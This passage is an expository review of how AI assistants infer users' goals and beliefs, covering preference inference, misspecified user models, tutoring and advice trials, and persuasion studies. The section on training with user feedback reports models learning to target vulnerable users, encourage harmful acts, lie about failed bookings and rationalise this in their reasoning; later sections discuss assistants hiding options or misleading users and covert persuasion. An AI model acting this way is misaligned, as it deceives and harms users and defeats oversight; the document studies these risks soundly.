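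The best moment also depends on the kind of help. Advice about tidier code is just as useful after a commit as before it, so waiting does almost no harm. But a programmer who can't run the program because the wrong environment is active may not reach a commit until someone points out the mistake. To measure the effect of timing alone, researchers would have to give the same suggestion at randomly chosen moments and compare how long people took to finish their work, including the time they needed to resume it after the interruption.

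## Assumptions and what happens when they fail

A rule for when to speak is only as good as the estimates it uses, and to make those estimates an assistant has to make assumptions about the user and itself. Most of the methods described so far depend on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What goes wrong if it is false | Warning sign | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Behavior reveals the mind** | The assistant serves the wrong goal or corrects the wrong belief | Very different explanations fit the user's actions equally well | Asking, or showing the user something and watching the response |
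| **The user model is roughly right** | Help causes errors | The user overcorrects | Testing the model on this user; milder interventions |
| **The user keeps responding the same way** | Old estimates mislead the assistant | Predictions about the user get worse over time | Estimating again; some occasions without help |
| **The assistant knows better on the point at issue** | A user who was right ends up wrong | The advice fails, or the user mentions something the assistant can't see | Showing the evidence and how reliable it is |
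| **Training rewarded the user's goal** | The assistant learns to please or mislead | Approval rises while results get worse | Rewarding results instead of approval |

### Behavior reveals the mind

Inverse planning infers what people want by assuming that they plan more or less sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions. The planner includes the person's false beliefs, habits and errors of reasoning. Together the two produce the person's policy $\pi$, meaning what the person does in every situation:

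$$p(R) = \pi$$

Even if the observer knows $\pi$ completely and would learn nothing from further watching, every reward function still fits, because some planner would turn it into exactly this behavior. Here are four explanations for why the programmer asks for a reinstall.

| | What the programmer wants | How the programmer plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensible** | The program to run | Reasonably, but with a false belief about the package |
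| **No goal** | Nothing | Types "reinstall it" regardless of any goal |
| **Behavior as the goal** | To do exactly what they are doing | Perfectly |
| **Reversed** | The program to fail | Always works against their own goal, with the same false belief |

Occam's razor, the usual way to choose among theories that fit equally well, favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that writes out the explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than a program for $\pi$. The "no goal" and "behavior as the goal" explanations are only a few lines longer, so they are among the simplest available. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs, which cancel out. These proofs assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short.

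They also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones because it has to record which of a person's habits are mistakes, which people disagree about. One objection is that the programmer's real goals and beliefs produced the behavior, so describing them may be the shortest way to reproduce it, just as physical laws concisely describe a long list of observations. That would remove the case for the two explanations that copy the behavior, but not for the reversed explanation. An assistant that accepted the reversed explanation would try to break the program.

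The assistant therefore needs information beyond the user's behavior. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) explains this using entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which is higher for a goal and a planner together than for the behavior they produce. Suppose a programmer may want the program to run or to fail, and may choose actions that serve that goal or defeat it, with all four combinations equally likely. Identifying the right combination takes two yes-or-no answers. The assistant can get one by observing whether the programmer's actions help or harm the program, and the other by asking, "Do you want this to run?"

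Even asking the user requires an assumption, because someone who always worked against their own goals would presumably answer backward too. But it is a modest assumption that people mostly answer such questions honestly, and people rely on it with each other all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and they see their result as a reason to look for the smallest set of them that works.

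Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two sets of assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. Both assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. That isn't enough alone, because the same behaviour also fits a person who has the opposite goal and consistently chooses the worst actions for reaching it. One set therefore adds that the person is close to optimal, and the other that the assistant knows the goal in some of the tasks. The researchers then trained a neural network to learn how simulated people planned. This could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network approximated planning so roughly that it lost more accuracy than it gained. Another approach is to specify the possible errors in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences together with false beliefs and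 a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, though several explanations often fit when only a few actions are observed.

Longer observation doesn't necessarily help. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible users would leave identical records but prefer different actions, any method that uses only the records will be wrong at least half the time for one of them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, give a case in which this happens. A user repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and perceives a success as a success with probability $u$ and a failure as a success with probability $v$. An option that really succeeds with probability $\mu$ then seems to succeed with probability

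$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose two tools work 80% and 40% of the time, and the user overlooks a quarter of the successes ($u = 0.75$, $v = 0$). The user then chooses exactly as an accurate person would with tools that work 60% and 30% of the time. In simulations with up to 800 choices per user, programs given only the choices identified biased users no better than chance. An observer that also had the outcomes could distinguish biased users from accurate ones, so an assistant that can check the outcomes has a large advantage over one that can only observe the user's choices.

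Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already expect. An observer can test for this bias by making an option fail several times in a row. An accurate user abandons the option, while a biased user keeps choosing it. In simulation, the test separated the two types in 16 rounds when the observer could dictate the user's choices, and in 27 when it had to wait for the user to pick the option. The test doesn't work for the user who overlooks successes, because that user perceives failures correctly.

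The researchers consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, and say that nobody should fabricate outcomes. They also warn that a user who holds on to a belief may be right. In the package case, the assistant can use a gentler version by showing the programmer where the package really is and seeing whether they change course.

Asking the user questions has limits too. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) cites evidence that people's first few answers to moral questions can be unstable and may not match their later preferences. But the assistant doesn't always need to know which interpretation is right. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) starts from the observation that one action may be acceptable under every remaining interpretation. In the package case, naming the active environment is such an action.

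### The user model is roughly right

In the lander experiment described earlier, the assistant exaggerated a tilt indicator for players who seemed to underestimate tilt. Suppose the user perceives a fraction $\theta$ of whatever angle the indicator shows, and the assistant estimates this fraction as $\hat\theta$. For a true tilt of $x$, it shows $x/\hat\theta$, and the user perceives

$$\theta \cdot \frac{x}{\hat\theta}.$$

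If the estimate is right, the user perceives $x$. Suppose the assistant assumes that everyone sees half the tilt, so it always doubles the angle. For a true tilt of 10°, different users would perceive the following.

| Fraction the user really perceives | True angle shown | Doubled angle shown | Effect of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.4** | 4° | 8° | Error falls from 6° to 2° |
| **0.5** | 5° | 10° | Error falls from 5° to 0° |
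| **0.6** | 6° | 12° | Error falls from 4° to 2° |
| **0.8** | 8° | 16° | Error rises from 2° to 6° |
| **1.0** | 10° | 20° | Error rises from 0° to 10° |

If the assistant doubles a 10° tilt on the indicator, a user who reads the indicator correctly will think the craft is tilting by 20°. This user would have made no error without the assistant. Doubling reduces the error only for users who perceive less than two-thirds of the tilt shown.

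The mistake is visible in how the craft moves. When the craft tilts 10° to the right, the indicator shows 20°. If the accurate user corrects by the angle they perceive, they turn the craft 20° to the left, which leaves it tilting 10° to the left. The indicator then shows 20° to the left, the user overcorrects again, and the craft swings back. An assistant that never checks its user model would attribute this to clumsy piloting.

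When the assistant is unsure how a user perceives something, a weaker intervention is safer. Suppose a user is equally likely to perceive half of a tilt or all of it. For a 10° tilt, the average squared error is 12.5 if the indicator shows the true angle and 50 if it shows double the angle. The best single setting multiplies the angle by 1.2, which lowers the average only to 10. The assistant would do much better to show the true angle a few times first and watch how far the user corrects, because it could then remove the error for either kind of user.

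Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how errors in a user model affect the goal that an assistant infers. They first prove that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead the assistant to infer a goal very far from the person's actual one, whatever set of actions it observes. The proof constructs a person whose behavior differs from the model at exactly the observed actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely to exist.

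Their second result is more encouraging. Let $w^*$ be the numbers that describe the user's true goal and $\tilde w$ the assistant's estimate of them, and let $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the user's real behavior and the behavior the model predicts. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde w - w^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

so a better model guarantees a smaller limit on the error. The constant $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that if making a goal more valuable has made some action less attractive, making the goal more valuable still never makes that action attractive again. Many ordinary biases meet this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that doesn't. They also assume that enough data would identify the goal, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

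To test this with people, the researchers recorded 10 players of the lander game and trained a program to imitate the whole group. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The assistant had to infer where the pad was. It made large errors when it assumed nearly perfect piloting, and the errors shrank steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behavior into its model. This is good evidence that bringing a model closer to users' real behavior helps, but a designer who doesn't know how users differ from the model may change it in the wrong direction.

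Other work is more pessimistic. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in a model of behavior can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that none of the three standard models of behavior is robust to even slight mistakes about how actions change the world or how much a person discounts later rewards.

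Part of the disagreement comes from the log-concavity condition. The guarantee can also be too loose to help, even when the user's mistake is tiny. For a user with false beliefs about how actions change the world, Hong and colleagues show that the gap between real and predicted behavior is at most $2|\mathcal{A}|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the size of the mistake, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 80,000 times the size of the mistake.

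*Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inference far more than the irrationality itself did. For example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward without noticing a better one farther away. An assistant that assumes ordinary planning with some random mistakes infers that the far reward isn't much better. It would avoid this error if it knew how far ahead the person looked.

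An assistant can also be wrong about which options the user had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't properly judge a cheaper product and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't realize this will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, under their true goal, of the options the robot thinks they had, and the robot infers something close to the opposite goal. Similarly, the programmer never considered switching environments, so an assistant shouldn't conclude that they prefer reinstalling to switching.

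Designers can also try to change people's answers to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether the wording of a question can do this. People compare two paths through a task, and the researchers ask either which reflects better decision-making or which has better immediate outcomes, depending on the preference model they plan to use. This is sensible when researchers and participants understand the question in the same way, but risky if the question leads people to judge by a standard they don't care about.

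### The user keeps responding the same way

An assistant usually learns its user model before it starts helping, and the help can then make the model out of date. For example, if a pilot at first perceives only half the tilt shown, the assistant can compensate by doubling the tilt on the indicator. But the pilot may improve with practice, and once they perceive more than two-thirds of the tilt shown, the doubling does more harm than good, even though the assistant's estimate was initially correct.

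Users may also come to rely on the assistant, like the programmer described at the start who stops diagnosing errors and always asks for a reinstall. If that request has probability 0.9 under either belief, it carries no information about which belief the programmer holds, and the correct posterior is the prior, 0.5. An assistant that still used the old likelihoods (0.9 and 0.1) would calculate a posterior of 0.9. It could discover the error by checking its past estimates, since users would turn out to hold only about half of the beliefs to which it gave 0.9.

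Reliance can also leave people less able to work alone, as the randomized tutoring study mentioned earlier found with an unrestricted chatbot. If the assistant occasionally lets the user try first, it can see what they can do without help, and the user gets some practice. This makes sense for someone who wants to learn, but it would annoy a programmer in a hurry.

Other users learn to ignore the assistant. Suppose again that a needed note saves 10 minutes and any interruption costs 2, so that the assistant should speak when the probability of need is above 0.2. If the user now ignores half of all notes but still loses time to every interruption, the threshold becomes

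$$p^* = \frac{2}{0.5 \times 10} = 0.4.$$

An assistant that keeps the old threshold and speaks at 0.3 will waste an average of half a minute each time and give the user more reasons to ignore it. If it spoke only when it was more certain, it might regain some of the user's attention, though the user would need time to notice the change.

Theory gives only partial guidance on users who change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that watches someone who is still learning a task. It proves that some methods for inferring the person's preferences work under certain assumptions about how the person learns, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. Hong and colleagues tried something similar with simulated lander pilots who had not finished training. The assistant's errors grew gradually as the difference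 between these pilots and its model increased. In practice, the problem is hard because the assistant's help affects how the person learns, and neither study includes this effect.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) deals with preferences that change over time. The agent asks questions before acting when it is unsure, and takes corrections afterward, which help reveal when an old preference is out of date. The proofs assume that a question with $m$ possible answers reduces the probability of a wrong action by a factor of at least $m$, so three yes-or-no questions would reduce it from 0.4 to 0.05 or less. They also assume that the answers are always true, but a user who is tired of being asked may not answer accurately.

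### The assistant knows better on the point at issue

An assistant that is usually right can still be wrong most of the times it disagrees with a particular user. Suppose both have to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely beforehand. The assistant is right with probability $a$, the user with probability $u$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is

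$$\frac{a(1-u)}{a(1-u) + u(1-a)}.$$

When the assistant and the user disagree, who is more likely to be right depends on how reliable each is about the particular fact in dispute. If the assistant is right 90% of the time and the user 60%, the assistant is right in 86% of their disagreements. If the user is right 95% of the time, that figure drops to 32%. A programmer who moved the package an hour ago may be that reliable about where it is, even if they know much less about Python than the assistant does.

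Users often know things that the assistant can't observe, such as what a colleague told them or what they tried before opening the chat. Besch and colleagues' wheelchair robot allows for this by letting the user correct its record of whether the microwave is open. An assistant trained only on cases like those in BASIS, where every user is mistaken, could easily learn to treat each disagreement as the user's error.

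Overconfidence makes such errors worse. Suppose a user is 95% sure of something, and an assistant that is right 90% of the time contradicts them. If the assistant reports its reliability accurately, a user who applies Bayes' rule multiplies odds of 19 to 1 by 1/9 and ends up 68% sure of their original view. If the assistant claims to be right 99% of the time, the odds become 19 to 99, and the user ends up only 16% sure of their original view, even though it is probably correct.

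Showing the evidence is safer than announcing a conclusion. If the assistant says, "I searched these two folders and found the package in the second," the programmer can reply that the second folder is an old backup. In technical work, the assistant can often also test its diagnosis directly. If the programmer switches environments and the same error appears, the assistant should doubt its own diagnosis before it doubts that the programmer followed the instructions.

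### Training rewarded the user's goal

An assistant can understand a user well and still use that understanding against them if its training rewarded something other than the user's goal. Developers have good reasons to train on user feedback, such as a thumbs-up. It is free and seems to measure whether people got what they wanted.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model can learn from user feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to simulated users, other language models rated the replies as those users would, and the researchers trained the model toward the highly rated replies and away from the poorly rated ones. They chose four situations in which a user might reward bad behavior.

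| Situation | Why the ratings mislead | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| **Talking to a chatbot therapist** | Users want support for a harmful plan | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| **Booking a trip** | Users can't see that the booking tool has failed, and dislike hearing about errors | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| **Considering a harmful act for the first time** | Users who go ahead have a good experience at first | To leave out the dangers |
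| **Asking about politics** | Users like agreement | To agree with extreme views |

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them from background information and encourage their harmful plans, while treating everyone else properly.

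An example shows why training favors this. Suppose gameable users approve of good advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time, while other users approve of good advice 80% of the time and harmful encouragement 10% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| **Good advice for everyone** | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790 |
| **Harmful encouragement for everyone** | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
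| **Harmful encouragement for gameable users only** | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

Targeting has the highest score by a small margin. Someone who read 50 random conversations would see about one with a gameable user. Targeting also requires accurate inference about the user, so an assistant that models its users better could do more harm under this kind of training.

The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and turned to subtler tactics, such as asking whether the user was sure about visiting New York in that weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect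 the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the model scored no differently on them than before training.

The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either, because it nearly always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. The researchers compare this to motivated reasoning in people, and note that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

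All of the users were simulated, so the experiments show what such training can produce but not how often it happens to real people. Williams and colleagues admit that the setting with harmful first-time acts was unrealistic. They found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which suggests that it wasn't limited to one small model. They also point to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, which had lower stakes but a similar incentive. In that study, models trained on ratings from real people learned to mislead the raters about answers to factual and coding questions.

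A paid rater is harder to target than a user because the model usually has no information about the rater, but it can still learn tricks that work on raters in general. For a task like booking, a developer could check that the reservation exists and reward the model for it. Personal advice leaves no such record, so someone has to decide what a good result would be and check for it well after the conversation ends.

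### When an aligned assistant hides information

An assistant with the right reward may still not show the user everything. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the user. The assistant and the user each see only part of the situation, and only the user knows the goal at the start. The assistant's action counts as interference if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the user more information. The paper identifies three reasons why even the best assistant may interfere.

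**The assistant has information it can't communicate directly.** A user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics chips. The assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system but can only remove entries from the list. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random from the full list succeeds a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the user always succeeds.

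This reason disappears if the assistant has no private knowledge or can send the user unlimited messages without any downside. But messages take time to read, and people misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to survive in practice. They also show that the filtered list can be more informative than the full one if the user knows the assistant's rule, because the user can then infer that each missing version is incompatible. If interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy in this way, an optimal assistant never needs to interfere. But a user who doesn't know the rule may think that the missing versions don't exist.

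**Misleading the user can reveal their preferences.** Suppose a user must choose between two computers on a cluster, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, observes which one the user picks, and uses that choice to schedule later jobs. This reason for misleading the user disappears if the user and assistant can communicate freely, or if the user plays optimally. But optimal play could require an odd convention, such as the user choosing the first machine to signal a preference for graphics machines.

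**The user makes mistakes.** A user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual would tell the user which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell them only which is better. Suppose the user follows the softmax rule from inverse planning with $\beta = 1$, so that they choose more reliably when more seems to be at stake. With the summary, the better setting always looks as though it is worth 4. The expected values are

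$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{summary:}\quad & 4 \times \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} = 3.93 \\
\text{manual:}\quad & \tfrac12\left(1 \times \frac{e}{e+1} + 7 \times \frac{e^7}{e^7+1}\right) = 3.86.
\end{aligned}
$$

The summary is slightly better, even though it leaves out something true. Emmons and colleagues attribute this to a long manual being easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The summary does better because it keeps the user from learning that a choice is unimportant and becoming careless about it. That is a less comfortable reason to withhold a fact, and it holds only if the softmax rule describes the user well.

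In one simulation, whether hiding options helped a user depended on how much the assistant knew and how carefully the user chose. The user chose one of five products, each with a value that was the sum of two parts. The user saw one part, and the assistant saw the other part for some of the products. The assistant could hide products from the user. When it had no private knowledge, hiding products only did harm. The more it knew, the more hiding helped. With a user who chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, which amounts to making the choice for them. With a more careful user, hiding too many products wasted what the user knew.

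Because assistants may hide things for good or bad reasons, Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they hide something and let users override it. For the CUDA list, a line reading "4 incompatible versions hidden" with a button to show them would keep nearly all of the benefit. On the cluster, by contrast, once the assistant admits that the graphics machine isn't real, it is just asking which kind of machine the user prefers, which it could have asked directly.

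## Testing whether the user was helped or manipulated

A notice such as "4 incompatible versions hidden" lets a user object to being steered, but it doesn't show whether the steering helped the user. Researchers have to measure that separately, and counting changed beliefs isn't enough, because a good tutor and a dishonest salesperson both change what people believe.

### Five measures and their blind spots

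| Measure | In the package case | How it misleads on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of belief** | Does the programmer know which environment is active? | True but one-sided facts can raise accuracy while steering a choice |
| **Confidence matched to accuracy** | When the programmer is 80% sure, are they right 80% of the time? | Someone who knows nothing and admits it does well |
| **Reaching the goal** | Does the program run? | The assistant may have done the work and left the false belief in place |
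| **Later performance without the assistant** | Can the programmer fix a similar error next month? | It counts against help for someone who only wanted the job done |
| **Endorsement after disclosure** | Does the programmer still approve after learning what the assistant was aiming for? | The influence may have produced the approval |

A common way to score confidence is the Brier score. It is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ that a person gives to a statement and the truth $y_i$, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

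$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A programmer who is 90% sure of every diagnosis and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. Another who is right equally often but claims only 60% confidence scores 0.24. Answering "fifty-fifty" to everything requires no knowledge and scores 0.25, which is better than the overconfident programmer's 0.33.

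AI advice can make people more confident but less accurate. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports a study in which access to AI advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, while accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. If the study had measured only how sure people felt, the advice would have seemed helpful.

A user's approval can also be misleading. In a study in *Science*, summarized by Stanford (2026), people who asked chatbots about personal conflicts preferred chatbots that agreed with them, even though these left them less empathetic and more convinced that they were right. Researchers can learn more by telling the user what the assistant was aiming for, what it left out and who stood to benefit, then asking whether the user still approves.

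The results are often most useful when the measures disagree. If the program runs but the programmer can't fix the next error, the assistant did the task without teaching anything. If the user's beliefs became more accurate but their approval drops sharply after disclosure, the assistant probably chose which facts to present for someone else's benefit.

### A trial that isolates the user model

A trial that compares an assistant with no help can show that the assistant works, but not that its estimate of the user contributed anything. Testing the estimate requires a third group that gets the same facts without tailoring. A fourth group can receive messages that the assistant wrote for another user, much as Ruan and colleagues gave models a different user's profile. Suppose such a trial of the package error produced these results.

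| Group | Fixes this error | Fixes a new error alone a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 40% | 30% |
| **Plain information:** a fixed note on the usual causes | 65% | 50% |
| **Fitted help:** a message based on the inferred belief | 80% | 45% |
| **Mismatched help:** a message fitted to another user | 60% | 40% |

Fitted messages did much better than no help on both measures. They added 40 points on the first error, but the fixed note alone added 25. A week later, programmers who had received the fixed note did better than those who had received fitted help, perhaps because they had to work out for themselves which cause applied. The mismatched group's results suggest that the other 15 points came from an accurate estimate and not just from a chattier style.

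The comparison that matters most is also the hardest to measure, because the difference is usually small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ between two percentages whose average is $\bar p$, a trial needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group. That is about 140 for the 15-point difference on the first error and about 1,600 for the 5-point difference a week later.

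The groups should also spend the same amount of time with an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had no information about the user, one had memory of earlier sessions, and one had a summary of a long questionnaire. With every version, repeated use was the main cause of changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed. Without the group whose chatbot had no information about them, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to the user model.

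The comparison group should also put in about as much effort as the group using the agent. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of an AI agent for career reflection in which the comparison group kept a journal on the same activities. Both groups wrote similar amounts, so the volume of writing is unlikely to explain differences between them. Of the 222 people assigned to the agent across two studies, 37 never began a conversation. Researchers should normally count such people in the agent's results, because those who drop out may differ from those who stay.

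Finally, some participants should start with correct beliefs, because an assistant that helps mistaken programmers may also talk others out of a correct diagnosis.

### AI tutors in classrooms

Two randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the one with the larger gain, which involved 1,763 students in 48 math classrooms across 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the classrooms used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini that uses questions to lead students toward an answer. For eight weeks, teachers built about half of their math lessons around it. In those lessons, they introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs and then led a class discussion.

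Scores on tests written by an outside company rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classrooms, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be tiny or nearly twice the estimate. Stronger students gained more, with each additional standard deviation of starting skill adding 0.195 to the effect. By that estimate, a student who began one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06 standard deviations.

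Gemini mostly behaved as a tutor should, asking guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and giving direct solutions in 2.1%. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that students' requests for solutions fell from 25% of their questions in the first week to 10% in the last. But the other classrooms carried on with ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate Gemini's contribution to the gain from those of the devices, the work in pairs and the lesson plan.

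The second trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), had weaker results. It ran for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. During daily remedial math sessions, randomly assigned students used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. The gain was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, or 0.14 for a full year of active participation. Khan Academy practice without AI produces similar gains.

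Students rarely used the tutor, Khanmigo. Nearly all tried it at least once, but the researchers described engagement as thin, according to LA School Report. In another tutoring program the outlet covers, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the planned two 30-minute sessions. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo is ready for a keen student who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

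A plausible reason for the difference between Sierra Leone and Tennessee is that teachers in Sierra Leone scheduled the use, which averaged about 15 hours per classroom. This is only a guess, because the countries, students and ordinary lessons also differed.

These trials provide little evidence about modeling learners. In Sierra Leone, two students shared each device, so Gemini often couldn't determine which of them had understood a step, and the teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts. In Tennessee, the tutor responded to questions, so it could get almost no information about a student who asked none. Both trials compared having a tutor with not having one. To test the methods described earlier, such as knowledge tracing, a trial would have to give two groups the same tutor but let it estimate what students know in only one group.

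### Advice that people follow

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) tested personal advice from GPT-4o, varying what the assistant knew. They recruited 2,302 people in the UK for a 20-minute conversation with it. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, and 59.5% of the control group said they had followed suggestions about their hobbies.

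People followed serious advice almost as often as trivial advice. Among those who called their problem very severe, 62% did what the chatbot suggested, and more than 60% of people given high-stakes advice followed it.

Discussing a personal problem did not make people happier than the control group, who discussed hobbies. Well-being rose briefly after both kinds of conversation, but it rose less after people discussed a problem, and the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the personal advice reported better well-being than those who didn't, but so did people who followed suggestions about hobbies. Without the control group, a study might have concluded that the personal advice worked.

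A larger version of the study, covering 6,474 people and three models, reached the same conclusion, according to the Japanese news article *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026). About 75% to 79% of people followed the advice, compared with 55.4% in the control group, with no lasting gain in well-being.

This is good evidence that one conversation can affect what people do, though participants reported their own behavior and may have exaggerated. It is weaker evidence that the advice was useless. The control group also spent 20 minutes chatting casually with a friendly chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how advice compares with no conversation at all. Measuring well-being can also miss the benefits of advice, since someone who sees a doctor about a sore knee may be better off without feeling happier three weeks later. The trial doesn't show that such advice is safe in general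 either, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

Lasting benefits may be easier to achieve with a system built to produce them. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students who had an app called Flourish did better over time on loneliness and belonging than students who didn't, but the effects were very small (standardized coefficients of −0.03 and 0.04).

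### Persuasion by experts and by machines

An assistant's influence is more worrying when someone other than the user picks the target. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems and human persuaders argued for assigned positions in text conversations. The AI moved people's agreement 8.2 percentage points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters were paid, had chosen the issues and had prepared in advance.

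The AI still led the debaters by 4.1 points after they had practiced against it and studied what it would have said in their place. The lead disappeared only when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better ($R^2 = 0.89$, where 1 would be a perfect fit) than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2 = 0.75$).

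Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims also left listeners feeling as well informed as true ones did. A user's impression of having learned something is therefore weak evidence that the assistant helped.

The AI also raised more money. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and talking with the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations disappeared within about four and a half months.

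### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In those experiments, people had agreed to a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own opportunities to raise the topic. They built a general-purpose chatbot, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular payments from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

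| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Shift in attitude, in standard deviations** | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| **Shift in support for $1,500 a month** | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| **Typical length of the argument** | 54 words per conversation that raised it | 212 words |

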